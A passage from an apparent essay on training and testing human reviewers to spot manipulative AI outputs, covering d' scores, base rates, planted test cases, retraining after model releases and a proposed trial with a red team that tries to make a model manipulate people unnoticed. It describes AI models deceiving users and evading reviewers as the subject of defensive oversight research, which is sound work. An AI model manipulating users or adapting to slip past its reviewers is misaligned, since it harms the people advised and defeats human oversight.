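which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction costs points.

Reviewers who are well calibrated in training won't automatically be well calibrated on the job. In a session where half the cases are manipulative, a well-calibrated "90%" means that the evidence favours manipulation by nine to one. At work, where one case in 1,000 is manipulative, the same evidence puts the chance of manipulation at about 0.9%. Trainees should do this conversion themselves a few times, because the result is hard to believe.

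The examination uses models and hidden goals that never appeared in the course. It also has to be long enough to give a precise score. With 100 manipulative and 100 honest outputs, a measured d' of 1.10 means the true value probably lies between about 0.7 and 1.5. With 25 of each, the range is roughly 0.35 to 1.85, which is too wide to decide how far to trust a reviewer.

Once reviewers start work, planted cases appear in their queues, and the software reveals each one right after the verdict so that nobody wastes time investigating it. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results will probably be somewhat better than real performance. The mix of manipulation types should change from month to month, with none absent for long. Scores could also give the rarest types more weight. In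 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although frequency still mattered more than reward.

International rules require airport screeners to retrain regularly, as *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains. The timing of reviewers' retraining should depend more on new model releases than on a fixed schedule. The day a new model is released, reviewers should take a short test on its outputs before being taught anything about it. If their scores have dropped, they should practise on labelled examples from the new model until the scores recover. Their verdicts must not be used to train the model, or the manipulation that remains will increasingly be the kind they miss.

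The last and least popular step will be to stop relying on a reviewer's hunches about a kind of manipulation if her d' for it is indistinguishable from zero. She should not pass or reject an output based on how it feels, and should instead use checks that don't depend on her impression, such as looking up what the answer left out or rerunning the conversation with one detail changed. She also shouldn't use her hunches to choose which outputs to check, since a random sample would find just as much manipulation.

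Reviewers need separate training and feedback for each kind of manipulation, because someone who is very good at spotting false urgency can still routinely miss omissions. There is some reason to expect reviewers to accept this. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, tend to know the limits of their expertise and refuse questions outside it.

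Letting unskilled people overrule a better method can make decisions less accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were lies with the help of an algorithm that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. That algorithm's accuracy was known, but nobody has comparable figures for detectors of AI manipulation outside a test collection. An organisation that let an untested tool overrule its reviewers might well do worse. Reviewers should always be free to report concrete evidence, such as a claim that turned out to be false, whatever their test scores.

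### A trial that would show whether it works

A proper experiment needs to randomly assign working reviewers to at least three groups. The first practises on the labelled collection with immediate feedback. The second practises on the same cases for the same time but isn't given the answers, so comparing the two groups shows whether feedback matters. The third spends the time on a conventional course about manipulation tactics. All the reviewers take a test beforehand.

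The main result would be reviewers' sensitivity (d') on 200 outputs, half of them manipulative, from models and with goals that no reviewer encountered in training. A team that didn't design the course should write this test. The smallest gain worth detecting might be 0.2, which is about ordinary people's total sensitivity to lies. If reviewers' true abilities vary by about 0.3, a standard calculation gives around 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Eighty per group would allow for dropouts and more than one comparison.

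Reviewers who do well on a test where half the cases are manipulative may still miss rare ones, so a second stage would follow participants through a month of ordinary work with 1% of outputs manipulative. At 200 outputs a day, each person would see about 40 manipulative outputs among 4,000. A third stage, after the next model release, would give half of each group a refresher on 50 labelled examples. Comparing the halves would show whether the skill still works on a new model's outputs and, if not, how well a short refresher restores it.

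The trial should also measure resistance, by having each person make a decision based on the advice. Half of each group would talk to the AI system, the other half would read transcripts of those conversations, and some people would get an honest version for comparison. The organisers could also ask people afterwards how much manipulation they thought there had been in the whole conversation, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did.

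Finally, a separate team would receive all the course materials and try to make a model manipulate people without graduates noticing. This is the hardest part of the trial, and probably the most informative about systems that adapt to their reviewers.

The organisers should say beforehand what each result would mean. If feedback raises d' on unseen models and goals, and the gain lasts through the month of ordinary work, reviewers can learn to recognise manipulation. If hits and false alarms rise together, the course has only made people more suspicious. If the gain appears only on familiar goals, reviewers have memorised the trainer's examples. Everyone should also judge another set of outputs with checks and tools available. If trained people do no better than untrained people when both have the tools, the money would be better spent on the tools.

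A smaller version could start with existing conversations from the physicians' trial and the bookshop experiment. The model's instructions are known in both, and both include conversations in which it wasn't told to promote a bad option or a sponsored book. A few dozen readers could practise on one set for a day and then be tested on the other. They might well fail, since medicine and bookselling have little in common, but the comparison would cost little and nobody seems to have tried it.
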